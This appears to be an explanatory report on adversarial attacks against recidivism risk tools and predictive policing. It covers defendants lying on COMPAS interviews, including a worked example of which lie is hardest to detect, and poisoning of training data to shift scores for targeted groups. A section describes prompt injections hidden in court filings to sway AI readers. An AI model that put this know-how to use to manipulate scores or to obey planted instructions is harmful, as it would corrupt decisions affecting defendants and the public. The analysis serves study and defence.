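# Adversarial attacks on recidivism scoring and predictive policing

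## What are recidivism scores and crime forecasts, and what counts as attacking one?

A recidivism score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, usually measured as a new arrest or conviction within a fixed period, often two years. Courts, prisons and probation offices in the United States use these scores when deciding whom to release and how closely to supervise them. Police forces use related tools to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, which is called predictive policing.

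Many people have a stake in what these tools produce. A defendant wants a low score, and the official who fills in the form may have a view about how the case should end. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt by such a person, or by an outsider who has broken into the system, to change the data, the rules or the output to get the result they want. How hard this is depends heavily on the tool, and the tools vary widely.

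### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

COMPAS is a commercial product from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, in *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, lists it as proprietary, with 137 items on subjects that include criminal history, the current charge, family, friends, work and recreation. Some items come from official records and the rest from the defendant's own answers. The Clearinghouse allows an hour for the assessment and lists an interview as required. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of replies to agencies considering the tool, allowed more options. Defendants could fill in the self-report part alone, staff could read the questions aloud word for word, or the two could have a looser guided discussion.

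The software turns the items into a raw score and then ranks that score against a comparison group of other offenders, called the norm group. The judge or probation officer sees a decile from 1 to 10. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a person with a 4 looks riskier than 30% of the norm group and less risky than 60% of it. Deciles 1 to 4 typically count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the decile is a rank, an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The rank also depends on which norm group the agency chooses, and Northpointe offered eight (male jail, female probation and so on). Agencies can also move the cut-off points. In Northpointe's example, a cautious rural county might start "high risk" of violence at 7 while a city keeps it at 8, so a man with a 7 would be high risk in the county and medium risk in the city.

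The predicted outcome also varies. Northpointe built its general recidivism scale to predict any arrest within two years. Michigan uses separate scales for violent and non-violent felonies, each with a three-year window, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). Many of the questions described in the manual do not count towards risk, which limits how far a defendant could lower the score through his answers. Most of the risk score comes from facts the person can no longer change, such as age at first arrest and past failures to comply with supervision. Many of the other answers feed "needs" scales, which staff use to plan treatment and supervision.

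The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, is much smaller, with nine factors. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists them: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The score for failing to appear in court uses four of these factors, the score for a new arrest uses seven, and a warning flag for a new violent arrest uses five.

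The model only adds up points for each factor and uses a table to convert the total to a score from 1 to 6. For example, with invented weights, a pending charge might add 1 point and a recent missed hearing 3. A defendant with both would have 4 points, which the table might convert to a score of 5. Without the missed hearing, he would have 1 point and might score 2. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the real weights and states that the tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography. The sum is simple enough to do on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits hand calculation to avoid human error. It also requires agencies to print the result for every factor on each report.

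The workings of COMPAS are private, but part of its input comes from the person being scored. The PSA is public, but its inputs are mostly past events in official records, which a defendant waiting for a bail hearing can do very little to change.

Courts and corrections agencies use risk scores at nearly every stage after arrest. Equivant, the vendor of COMPAS, has modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison and parole, according to its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019). At the bail stage, a judge reads the PSA alongside the Release Conditions Matrix, a local table that matches scores to conditions of release. At sentencing, Michigan's probation agents have completed a COMPAS assessment for every presentence report since February 2014. The Michigan Department of Corrections says the results inform the supervision plan but do not determine whether agents recommend prison or probation.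 The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* because factors independent of the COMPAS score also supported it. In prison, staff use the results to help assign programmes, and a separate version, COMPAS Reentry, informs the parole decision.

At each of these points, a person formally makes the decision. Northpointe expected staff to override the COMPAS risk level in 8% to 15% of cases. The score still has considerable weight in the other cases, but because staff can override it, someone who wants a particular outcome may not need to tamper with the software.

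### Forecasting places and people

The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) defines predictive policing as the use of analytical techniques to identify places, times or people as likely targets for police intervention. The idea spread after 2009, when the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop models. Two types of tool emerged in practice, place-based tools that forecast locations and person-based tools that forecast individuals.

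Place-based forecasting relies on the observation that crime clusters, and that one crime often precedes another nearby. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said that in Philadelphia, in the two weeks after a shooting, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. One early commercial tool used a self-exciting point process, a type of model borrowed from the study of earthquakes and aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the expected rate of crime nearby. The software marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet on a map, and officers patrolled them. Another early product added the season, the day of the week and sporting events. A third looked for street features that tend to attract trouble, such as petrol stations open late at night.

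All of them learn from recorded crime, which differs from actual crime because calls depend on who telephones the police and arrests depend on where the police already are. The earthquake-inspired tool used calls for service and incident reports but not arrests.

Many of these first programmes have since ended or changed form. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who opened the National Academies session, said that predictive analytics are now commonly part of everyday police systems, and several speakers noted that the term "predictive policing" has fallen out of wide use. A buyer in 2026 is more likely to find forecasting sold as one feature of a larger package. For example, Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, writes for the American Civil Liberties Union that in July 2025 he noticed Flock Safety, a major supplier of automated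 licence plate readers, advertising alerts about drivers with "suspicious" movements. Files that *Wired* later obtained described a newer Flock system, already in use by some police, that could search plate readings together with arrest records, case files and data from commercial brokers.

The US Border Patrol runs a programme of this kind nationwide. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, reported for the Associated Press that the agency monitors millions of drivers through a network of cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels. Software reads each number plate and links it to a location. The agency uses these readings to build what it calls "patterns of life", and an algorithm flags unusual ones for a human to inspect. Agents may then tip off local police, who look for a traffic offence to justify a stop,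 such as the wrong window tint or a dangling air freshener. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the stated reason conceals the tip. Driving on backcountry roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region can all attract attention. The reporters could not determine exactly how the algorithm defines an unusual route.

In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott under the programme, at the Border Patrol's request, as he drove back to Houston from an overnight business trip to Carrizo Springs. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. He sued, and a Texas jury recently sided with him, as Stanley notes. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously and produced no records, gave Tau and Burke very different accounts of how well the method works. One said that 85% of stops turned up contraband once he had learned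 the patterns. The other, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), says that strict policy and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers.

By autumn 2026 the same approach had extended to bank data. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police for stops. 404 Media found the units in two of the agency's twenty sectors, Spokane and Laredo, and CBP declined to say whether others exist, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data to Decide Who Gets*. Palantir developed another tool, for immigration enforcement, that assigns an "Address Confidence" score to places where a deportation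 target may live. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cites an officer who used it to choose where to raid and testified that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

The Border Patrol already considers that people may try to evade it. A former official told Tau and Burke that its analysis includes whether drivers are purposely avoiding checkpoints, and CBP resisted a request for records in Texas by arguing that the records would help people "avoid detection".

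### The path of a case, and who can touch it

Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting in a county that uses the PSA. The officer writes a report and a clerk enters a charge code. Everyone after that works from the record rather than returning to the event. Before the bail hearing, staff search local databases and mark which of the nine factors apply. *Pretrial Readiness*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, describes this as the usual procedure. Those marks are the features, or inputs, and the model is the points table. The software returns a score of 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court and no violence flag. The judge reads these results alongside the local matrix, hears the lawyers and releases him.

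Three weeks later he misses a hearing. The PSA counts this as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so the same conduct produces different data depending on whether the judge lets the absence pass. If the court issues a warrant, the missed hearing enters its database and becomes a feature in the man's next assessment. It also becomes a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, in any dataset that researchers later use to test the tool or recalculate its weights.

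With COMPAS, the path starts with an interview or questionnaire as well as an arrest. With a place-based forecast, the loop can run much faster. A resident reports a burglary, a dispatcher logs it, the software raises the forecast for that box on the map, a patrol car goes there, and new reports from the area can enter the next forecast. The table shows who can reach which part of the process. The motives it lists are hypothetical.

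| Who | What they might want | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | A lower score | Interview and questionnaire answers |
| Member of the public | More patrols on a street, or fewer | Calls and crime reports |
| Clerk | To do a favour, or to clear a backlog | Records, charge codes, the entries that become features |
| Officer | Grounds for a stop, better crime figures | Incident reports, arrests, the response to a forecast |
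| Agency | A smaller caseload, a stricter policy | Norm group, cut-off points, release matrix, overrides |
| Vendor | Good validation results, a renewed contract | Code, weights, training data |
| Intruder | Money, disruption, help for someone in the system | Whatever the stolen account or server opens |

The defendant is the obvious person to suspect of an attack but has among the fewest opportunities to change a score, and almost none under the PSA. Insiders have far more opportunities, and most of them could change a result without knowing anything about how the model works. Officers are unusual because the arrests they make are both inputs to future scores and the outcome those scores predict.

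### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

The standard vocabulary comes from computer security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a predictive system perform badly at its intended task and produce the predictions an adversary wants. An attacker can cause one by evasion, once the model is in use, or by poisoning, while it is being trained.

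In evasion, the attacker changes the inputs for one case and leaves the model as it is. A defendant attempts evasion if he falsely tells the COMPAS interviewer that he has a steady job. Much of the research on evasion deals with images altered so that a classifier gets them wrong, even though they look the same to a human. Similarly, the defendant's lie changes his answers but not his real chance of reoffending. If he actually finds work and becomes less likely to reoffend because of it, that isn't evasion, because a lower score is correct.

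Poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns or updates its forecasts. Residents would poison a forecast if they filed false burglary reports about a street and caused the software to predict burglaries there. This can affect people elsewhere, since patrols sent to one street are not on another. How quickly poisoning takes effect depends on the tool. A place-based model that updates daily could incorporate a false report by the next morning. False outcomes in the court records behind a fixed points scale like the PSA would not change its weights until somebody recalculated them, which might take years.

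Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. An example would be a vendor employee using the private COMPAS weights to calculate which answer would move a particular person from high to medium risk. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and relies on its outputs. An example would be a consultant who had seen hundreds of completed questionnaires with their deciles and guessed from them which answers raise the score. NIST calls everything in between grey-box. An attacker who has the PSA's published formula but not its training data is strictly in the grey-box category, though the formula is all an attacker needs for a points table.

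Laboratory results on black-box attacks need care when applied to courts. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, which is a small number for an online service that answers automatically. A defendant gets one query, and Northpointe suggested waiting at least eight to twelve months before a reassessment. Only people with a staff login could realistically make a thousand queries.

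Real attackers may not bother with optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages could not classify confidently. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping and blurring. By analogy, a false entry in a court file is a more plausible threat than calculated changes to 137 questionnaire items. NIST's taxonomy leaves ordinary break-ins to traditional cybersecurity, but the harm to someone jailed because of a false record is the same either way.

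### Attack, gaming, honest error and bias

Vassilev and colleagues also exclude plain inaccuracy from their subject, mainly through the word "deliberate" in their definition. For example, a PSA form might show no missed hearing in the past two years when there was one. That is an honest error if a staff member confused two men with the same name, but a very simple attack if a clerk deleted the entry to help a friend.

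Gaming lies between the two. The person intends to change the result but uses moves that the rules allow, such as enrolling on a training course the week before an interview with no intention of attending. Agencies can also game a score. Setting the cut-off for "high risk" is within an agency's authority, and Northpointe presented it as a way to reflect local policy. An agency that has run out of supervision officers can raise the cut-off, which moves some people from high to medium risk without altering any data or breaking any rule. The same change by an employee without authority would be an attack.

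Data can be biased without anyone intending it, and possibly without any false entries. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. Each arrest record may be accurate, but the data are still distorted by which events were recorded. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues kept police-generated variables such as arrests out of their algorithm for predicting victimisation.

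A wrong score looks the same whichever of these produced it. To call it an attack, somebody has to show what a particular person meant to do and, usually, that they had no authority to do it. Software can help only a little with this. Northpointe built checks into COMPAS for defensive, random and inconsistent answers, and calibrated them to flag the most suspect 5% to 10% of people. A flag means that someone's answers are unusual compared with other people's, but the interviewer can't tell from it whether the person lied or misread the questions. Northpointe itself listed both false reporting and missing data as possible reasons for the same alert.

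## Can a defendant lower their own risk score?

A defendant can lower a risk score only through the inputs he supplies himself. In a COMPAS interview, these include his answers about work, money, friends, drug use and attitudes to crime. The PSA relies almost entirely on facts he can't change, such as his age and recorded convictions, so he has almost no way to lower that score.

Inputs that a defendant cannot change, such as age, can strongly affect the score. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a type of man, usually over 40, with a history of drink-driving or domestic violence. The risk scales class this type as low risk, partly because his age lowers the score. A 22-year-old cannot get that reduction, however he answers the questions.

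Some of the inputs a defendant controls are easier to verify than others. An employer or a payslip can confirm a job, and a school can confirm a diploma, but nobody has a record of whether he feels bored or thinks some people deserve to be robbed.

### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates the chance of rearrest within two years from three facts. All the numbers here are invented:

log-odds = −1.5 + 0.3 × prior convictions + 0.8 if unemployed + 0.7 if friends have criminal records

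Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that the software can add the effects of different facts. To turn the total back into a probability, the software computes 1 / (1 + e^−total). A total of 0 means 50%, a positive total means more than 50%, and a negative total means less.

For example, a man might have three prior convictions, no job, and friends with criminal records. If he admits the last two, his total is −1.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.9, or a risk of 71%. The court already has his convictions, so he can vary only his answers about work and friends, which gives four possible sets of answers.

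| What he tells the interviewer | Total | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admits both | 0.9 | 71% |
| Denies only that his friends have records | 0.2 | 55% |
| Denies only that he is unemployed | 0.1 | 52% |
| Denies both | −0.6 | 35% |

The two lies halve his estimated chance of rearrest, although his record and his real chance stay the same. If the court's cut-off for high risk were 60%, either lie alone would put him below it. In this model, the two lies together subtract 1.5 points, as much as five prior convictions add. A man with eight priors who told both lies would therefore get the same 71% as a man with three who told the truth.

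The benefit depends on his starting risk. With 20 priors, the same two lies would move him only from 99.8% to 98.9%. Such lies matter most to people in the middle of the range, where courts are also likely to find the decision hardest.

The defendant would not need to know the weights, since most people can guess that having a job looks better than being unemployed. A real COMPAS score would probably change less than this, because it depends mostly on facts the defendant can't change, and a small change in the raw score may not change the decile.

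### What the lie scale and the random-responding test can catch

COMPAS has two checks on a person's answers, and neither compares them with the facts. One, the Lie Scale, includes questions about feeling unhappy or angry that can be answered "never." Almost everyone has felt angry, so a person who chooses "never" is probably describing themselves too favorably or not paying attention. Extreme answers, and a pattern of them, trigger an alert.

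This works against people who exaggerate all their virtues. The man in the example could pass by admitting that he sometimes loses his temper, and still claim a job he does not have. An honest man could also fail if he thought the question was about the past week.

The random-responding test uses 37 pairs of items whose answers normally go together. In a made-up example, people who say they are often bored usually also say they have too little to do. Someone who ticks boxes without reading will contradict himself on many of these pairs. A careful liar passes by keeping his answers consistent, while someone who reads poorly may fail.

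The test flags the 5% of respondents who look most random, however many people answered at random. In a group of 1,000, it would flag 50. If 10 people had answered at random, at least 40 of those flags would be false. If 200 had, the test would miss at least 150 of them.

An alert could lead to closer supervision, even for someone who only misread the questions. The *Practitioners Guide* lists concerns about either check among the aggravating factors that can justify overriding the recommended level of supervision, alongside gang membership and the severity of the offence.

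### How honest are offenders in practice?

Psychologists have studied this mostly through questionnaires that measure socially desirable responding, the tendency to describe oneself too favourably. They distinguish impression management, which is deliberate, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering account. A common questionnaire has 20 items for each, and one of the impression management items is "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught".

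*Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures* (Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere, 2018) pooled 17 independent studies of offenders who had completed this questionnaire along with others on criminal attitudes, antisocial personality or substance misuse. Offenders who scored higher on impression management reported slightly fewer problems on the other questionnaires, as would be expected if they were faking. The average correlation was −0.158, so impression management accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in the other answers. The correlation for self-deception was −0.120.

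Some studies with weak results also seem to have gone unpublished. When Hildebrand and colleagues adjusted for this, the impression management figure shrank to about −0.07, though they treat the adjustment as a check rather than a better estimate. The link was stronger for antisocial personality (−0.317) than for criminal attitudes (−0.119), perhaps because someone who wants to look good may find it easier to deny a bad temper than to work out which opinions about the police count against them.

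Even the small correlation may not be due to lying. Some antisocial people don't care what others think of them, so they answer honestly, scoring low on impression management and admitting to more problems. Hildebrand and colleagues cite a study of child sex offenders in which correcting for socially desirable answers barely improved predictions of reoffending. But they also cite a study of 11,370 offenders in which those with high impression management scores expressed fewer antisocial attitudes yet were more likely to have committed the worst crimes, such as homicide, and the researchers concluded that these people were not as nice as they claimed.

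Most participants in the pooled studies had no reason to lie, because researchers collected their answers and nothing depended on them. In studies where the answers could affect something like parole, the correlation was much stronger, at −0.354, but there were only two such studies. The meta-analysis included no questionnaires about criminal friends, employment, family or leisure, so it provides no direct evidence on either of the lies in the worked example.

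*Do offenders lie* (2014), from the research branch of Correctional Service of Canada, the federal prison service, is more reassuring. It summarizes five papers on men serving federal sentences. Risk questionnaires predicted outcomes such as success on release about as well for men who scored high on socially desirable responding as for men who scored low. The more criminally oriented men were also less likely to use impression management. In one paper, men were no more dishonest when told their answers would affect their release than when told the answers were for research.

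That last result conflicts with the two incentive studies in the meta-analysis, and the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. The Canadian summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real. The psychologist Jeremy Mills co-wrote four of the summary's five papers, and two of those, each with 172 violent offenders, are also in the meta-analysis, so the two reviews don't independently confirm each other. The prison service had a practical interest in the answer, since it relies on self-report and calls it an efficient way to collect information.

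### Why studies of faking can give a different answer

All of this research concerns how offenders ordinarily answer questionnaires. In a faking study, researchers instead ask people to answer as if they were trying to look low-risk, then compare the result with honest answers from the same people or a similar group. This measures how far people can move a score if they try.

The two kinds of study can reach different results without either being wrong. Imagine 100 defendants who all match the man in the example, five of whom deny both facts. The average estimate falls from 71% to about 69%, a change that a study of the whole group could easily miss, yet each of the five has lowered his own estimate by 36 percentage points. A prison service deciding whether to keep using a questionnaire might reasonably care about the average, but a judge with one of the five in front of her can't use it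 to see how far he has lowered his estimate.

Measuring accuracy across the group can also miss faking if everyone does it. If every defendant lowered his score by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the scores would predict reoffending as well as before. COMPAS may already adjust for some of this, because its norm groups come from more than 30,000 real assessments from 2004 and 2005, and the people in them presumably flattered themselves too. If so, an ordinary amount of flattery now gives a defendant no advantage, and an unusually frank defendant looks riskier than he is.

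Neither design reproduces the incentives of a real case. Participants in a faking study may lie more boldly than a defendant who thinks the probation officer will call his employer, because they risk nothing if they overdo it. People in ordinary research may lie less than a defendant would, since they have little to gain from it.

### Attacks on models that use tables

Computer scientists start with a trained model and use an algorithm to search for input changes that alter its output. Most of these algorithms were designed for images, whereas risk tools use tabular data, in which each row is a person and each column a fact such as age or number of convictions. A typical attack algorithm calculates how a small change in each input would affect the model's error, then changes the inputs in the direction that increases the error. Many versions repeat this until the prediction flips.

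He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, tested attacks using public COMPAS data. They used 7,214 records released by the news organisation ProPublica and trained three models of their own to sort people into "High" or "Medium-Low" risk. They did not attack the COMPAS software itself. The attacks were white-box, meaning they relied on access to the model's internals. Three of them succeeded about 79% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A fourth succeeded about 70% of the time on two of the models and 21% on the third.

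The 80% figure probably understates how often the best attacks flipped a model's prediction. He et al. counted an attack as successful when the model's answer afterward was wrong. The models were already wrong about a fifth of the time, and flipping a wrong answer makes it right. An attack that flipped every prediction would therefore score about 80%, the same as the models' original accuracy. The reported success rates for the three strongest attacks are within one percentage point of each model's original accuracy.

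However, almost none of this would help a defendant. The attacks changed about four features per record, mostly numerical ones such as age, number of prior convictions and length of stay. One attack, DeepFool, also changed people's race or sex. Out of 1,443 altered records for each model, it changed race in 8 when attacking a logistic regression, the type of model in the worked example. Against a neural network, it changed sex in 36 and race in 16. The neural network counts are less certain because the paper gives the same figures for an unrelated German credit dataset, which suggests a copying error in one of the two tables. The other three attacks changed neither race nor sex, but only because they couldn't alter features stored as categories.

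Two of the altered records contain changes no defendant could make. The originals described men aged 80 and 83 with no prior convictions. DeepFool changed both men's ages to 18, gave them 38 priors each, and changed their race. In one record it left the age group as "Greater than 45", which contradicted the new age. The changes also raised both men's risk from "Medium-Low" to "High", the opposite of what a defendant wants.

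*TabAttackBench* (2025), a later benchmark with a larger set of COMPAS records, has the same limitation, because an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong prediction, whether the score goes up or down. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that many attacks ignore whether a change is possible in real life. Those that do consider it mainly prevent changes to features such as age or blood type. The review cites one test of attacks using generative models where up to 99% of the altered records violated the data's constraints.

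### Adding feasibility and cost

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, gave the attacker a budget and let him make any feasible change whose cost fits within it. In a second version, he attacks only if the gain minus the cost exceeds some minimum. These definitions suit tables better than the one usually used in research on image models, which requires the change to be too small for a person to see. Changing the device in a payment record from an Android phone to an iPhone is neither visible nor invisible, but it does cost the fraudster something. Research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their features at a cost to get a better result, rests on a similar idea.

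The defendant in the worked example fits this description. He needs only one lie to get below a 60% cut-off. Claiming to have a job lowers his score slightly more, but one phone call could expose the lie. Denying that his friends have criminal records still gets him to 55% and is harder to disprove, so an attacker who weighed the risk of being caught would choose that lie.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured how such limits affect an attack, using data on phishing websites, bank marketing and personal income. Their system first searches real records for combinations of values that almost never occur together. One rule in the bank data, for example, is that a client the bank never contacted can't have a recorded response to an earlier campaign. The attack then looks for small changes to a few features that flip the prediction, and finally adjusts the altered record to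 fit the rules. Successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of the features on average.

When a standard attack had no information about the rules, only 3.3% of its altered records in the phishing data both fooled the model and obeyed the rules. Building the rules into the attack raised the rate to 67.1%, and CaFA reached 87.6%. A success rate that ignores feasibility can therefore be almost meaningless, but an attack designed to produce feasible records can still succeed often.

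Making an altered record obey rules learned from data is still easier than making the matching change in the world. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each one by hand to match its altered record. At best, they succeeded with six. The learned rules didn't help, because the system had missed some subtler relationships. An attack that just changed as few features as possible did equally well.

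Later work routinely includes feasibility limits. For example, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests newer models for tabular data with an attack that takes such limits as an input. However, none of the three datasets in CaFA covers defendants or reoffending. A phisher also has far more freedom than a defendant, because he can rewrite the whole web page until something works, while a defendant controls only a few answers and gives them once.

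A realistic test of a court's risk tool would therefore start by holding fixed every input the defendant can't influence. In the PSA, that is nearly all of them. For a questionnaire, the test would then try the possible answers to the remaining questions, as the table above does for two questions. When so few questions remain, this doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm.

### Language models that read case files

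COMPAS and the PSA take ticked boxes and numbers as input, so a defendant can't add persuasive text. That would change if a court or probation office used a language model to summarise a case file or suggest a level of risk. The file may contain letters, statements and filings that the defendant or their lawyer wrote. These could contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to try to make the model follow its instructions instead of the user's.

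People have already hidden text in court filings to try to manipulate any AI that reads them. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a man representing himself in a Connecticut civil case hid instructions in a filing for any AI reading it to take his side. Someone at the court noticed odd blank space on the page. The judge said that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the attempt could not have worked there, and the man described it as an audit of the court's systems. He lost the right to file electronically, which SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes as probably the first sanction of its kind in the United States. A court in Brazil fined lawyers $16,000 over a similar attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with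 prompt injection*. That court did use AI, and its system flagged the hidden text.

Laboratory tests of how easily legal text misleads these models have had mixed results. *J&H* (2025) added mistakes that occur in real legal work, such as typing errors, near-synonyms for legal terms and wrongly retrieved statutes. Such mistakes tend not to mislead legal experts, but the typing errors were likely to mislead the models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses subtler edits designed to lead a model step by step to a wrong conclusion.

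*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that eight models resisted emotional stories when they had explicit rules to apply, so a tearful letter might have little effect on a model that scores a fixed checklist. But the test used natural stories rather than ones written to defeat the models, and the paper warns against treating the result as general immunity to manipulation.

None of these experiments measured whether planted text can lower an estimate of reoffending, but an existing method could be used to test this. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) checks models for bias by having them pass sentence under Chinese criminal law on the same case facts with one detail changed, such as the defendant's gender. Before buying a system, a court could similarly run each case with and without a planted passage and compare the results.

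### Checking answers against records

The most direct defence against a false answer is to check it. If the probation officer in the worked example asks for a payslip, the lie about the job fails and the estimate can't fall below 55%. Unlike the lie scale, this check works even when the man's other answers don't look suspicious.

If an office carried out 5,000 assessments a year and spent an extra 20 minutes on each to confirm work and address, the checks would take almost 1,700 hours of staff time, or roughly one full-time job. Checking one case in five at random would cut this to about 330 hours. A defendant who lied would then have a 20% chance of being caught, which might be enough to deter lying if the penalty were serious. Both calculations use invented figures, and the actual time would depend on how quickly employers and landlords reply. A slow reply before a bail hearing could keep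 the defendant in jail longer.

Checking defendants' answers can harm those who told the truth. If a probation officer calls an employer to confirm a job, the employer learns of the arrest and might fire the defendant. Payslips or tax records would make the call unnecessary, but people paid in cash may have neither.

Other answers are much harder to verify. To check whether a defendant's friends have criminal records, staff would have to find out who the friends are and then search police databases for people whom nobody has accused of anything. For answers about attitudes, there are no records to check. The Correctional Service of Canada acknowledges that what offenders report is often difficult to confirm. Records can also be wrong, and staff can score them incorrectly, as happened in San Francisco.

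An agency could instead leave uncheckable answers out of the risk score and use them only to plan treatment. Defendants could then no longer lower their scores by lying about friends or attitudes, but the scores would be somewhat less accurate if honest answers help to predict reoffending. The *Practitioners Guide* suggests daily calls about drug and alcohol testing as one task for people with a substance abuse problem, so a defendant who uses drugs would still have a reason to deny it.

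## How far can tampered training data change a recidivism model?

Someone who alters the records used to build a recidivism model can change other people's scores for as long as the model stays in use, whereas a defendant who lies in an interview changes only his own. In laboratory tests on real court data, altering about 50 of 5,000 recorded outcomes could reverse the prediction for roughly one person in four, if the adversary chose the 50 to target that person. Attacks that changed results for whole racial groups generally added hundreds of records.

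Researchers ran all of these tests on models they trained themselves, not on a tool that a court uses. The training data describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, and ProPublica released it with its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. The models predict whether police will rearrest a person within two years, and they don't reproduce the COMPAS score.

### How a few records can move a prediction

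Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 5,000 old cases. Of these, 200 involve unemployed men under 25, and police rearrested 90 of those men within two years. A simple model that uses the group's past rate gives each new defendant in that group a 45% risk. If "high risk" means more than 50%, the model classifies him as low risk.

An adversary who wants the model to rate such men as high risk could change the label on 11 of their records from "not rearrested" to "rearrested", altering 0.22% of the data. The group's rearrest rate would become 101 out of 200, or 50.5%, and the model would rate every future defendant of this kind as high risk. An adversary who could only add records would need 21 invented men, all rearrested, to reach 111 out of 221. Flipping a label has about twice the effect of adding a record because it removes one outcome and adds the opposite one.

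The developer might not notice the tampering. On untampered data, the model's correct predictions for these 200 men fall from 110 to 90, which lowers its accuracy across all 5,000 cases by only 0.4 percentage points.

### The adversary's problem and the developer's problem

That calculation was easy because the model looked at one group's rate. In a regression model, each record shifts all the weights at once, so the adversary has to work out how the developer's software would respond to each bad record he might add. This makes poisoning two problems, one nested inside the other. The adversary chooses a record, and the developer then fits a model to the mixture of good and bad data. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, write this as follows, with the notation slightly simplified here:

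maximise over x_c: A(x_c, y_c) = L(D_val, θ′)

where θ′ minimises L_train(D_train + (x_c, y_c), θ)

and x_min ≤ x_c ≤ x_max

The middle line describes how the developer trains the model. D_train is the honest training data, and x_c and y_c are the features and label of the record the adversary adds. θ is the model's weights, and L_train measures how badly a given set of weights fits the data. The software chooses θ′, the weights that make L_train smallest, and treats the adversary's record like any other.

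The top line is the problem the adversary is trying to solve. D_val is a separate set of clean records he uses to test the resulting model, and L measures how much damage the model does on them. He keeps adjusting the features of the record he added to increase the total damage, A. The last line keeps each feature within the range found in real data. This rules out a man with 500 convictions, but the formula still allows implausible combinations of features, such as an 18-year-old with 30 convictions.

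An adversary who wants to hurt one group and favour another defines the damage like this:

L = Σ ℓ(x_k, y_k, θ) over the unprivileged group + λ Σ ℓ(x_j, y_j, θ) over the privileged group

Here ℓ is the model's error on one person. In the paper, "unprivileged" means the group the adversary wants to hurt, and "privileged" means the group he wants to favour. λ is the size of the unprivileged group divided by the size of the privileged group, which stops the larger group from dominating the total.

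The adversary chooses the labels in this formula regardless of people's actual outcomes. He gives everyone in the unprivileged group a favourable label and everyone in the privileged group an unfavourable one. Then he looks for the poisoned training record that makes the model's predictions differ from these labels as much as possible. This pushes the model towards unfavourable predictions for the unprivileged group and favourable ones for the privileged group.

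The algorithm finds the record by starting with a real one and flipping its label. It then repeatedly moves the features a small step in the direction that increases the damage, and stops when further steps add almost no damage. It flips the label because a record that the model already classifies correctly has almost no effect on the weights, which would leave the algorithm with no direction to move in.

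### Attacks on the Broward County data

Solans and colleagues tested the method on records of 6,167 people, with 18 features for each. They ran it as both a white-box and a black-box attack. In the black-box attack, the adversary had only other records drawn from the same population. The adversary trained a substitute model on these, used it to craft the bad records, and then added the bad records to the real training set.

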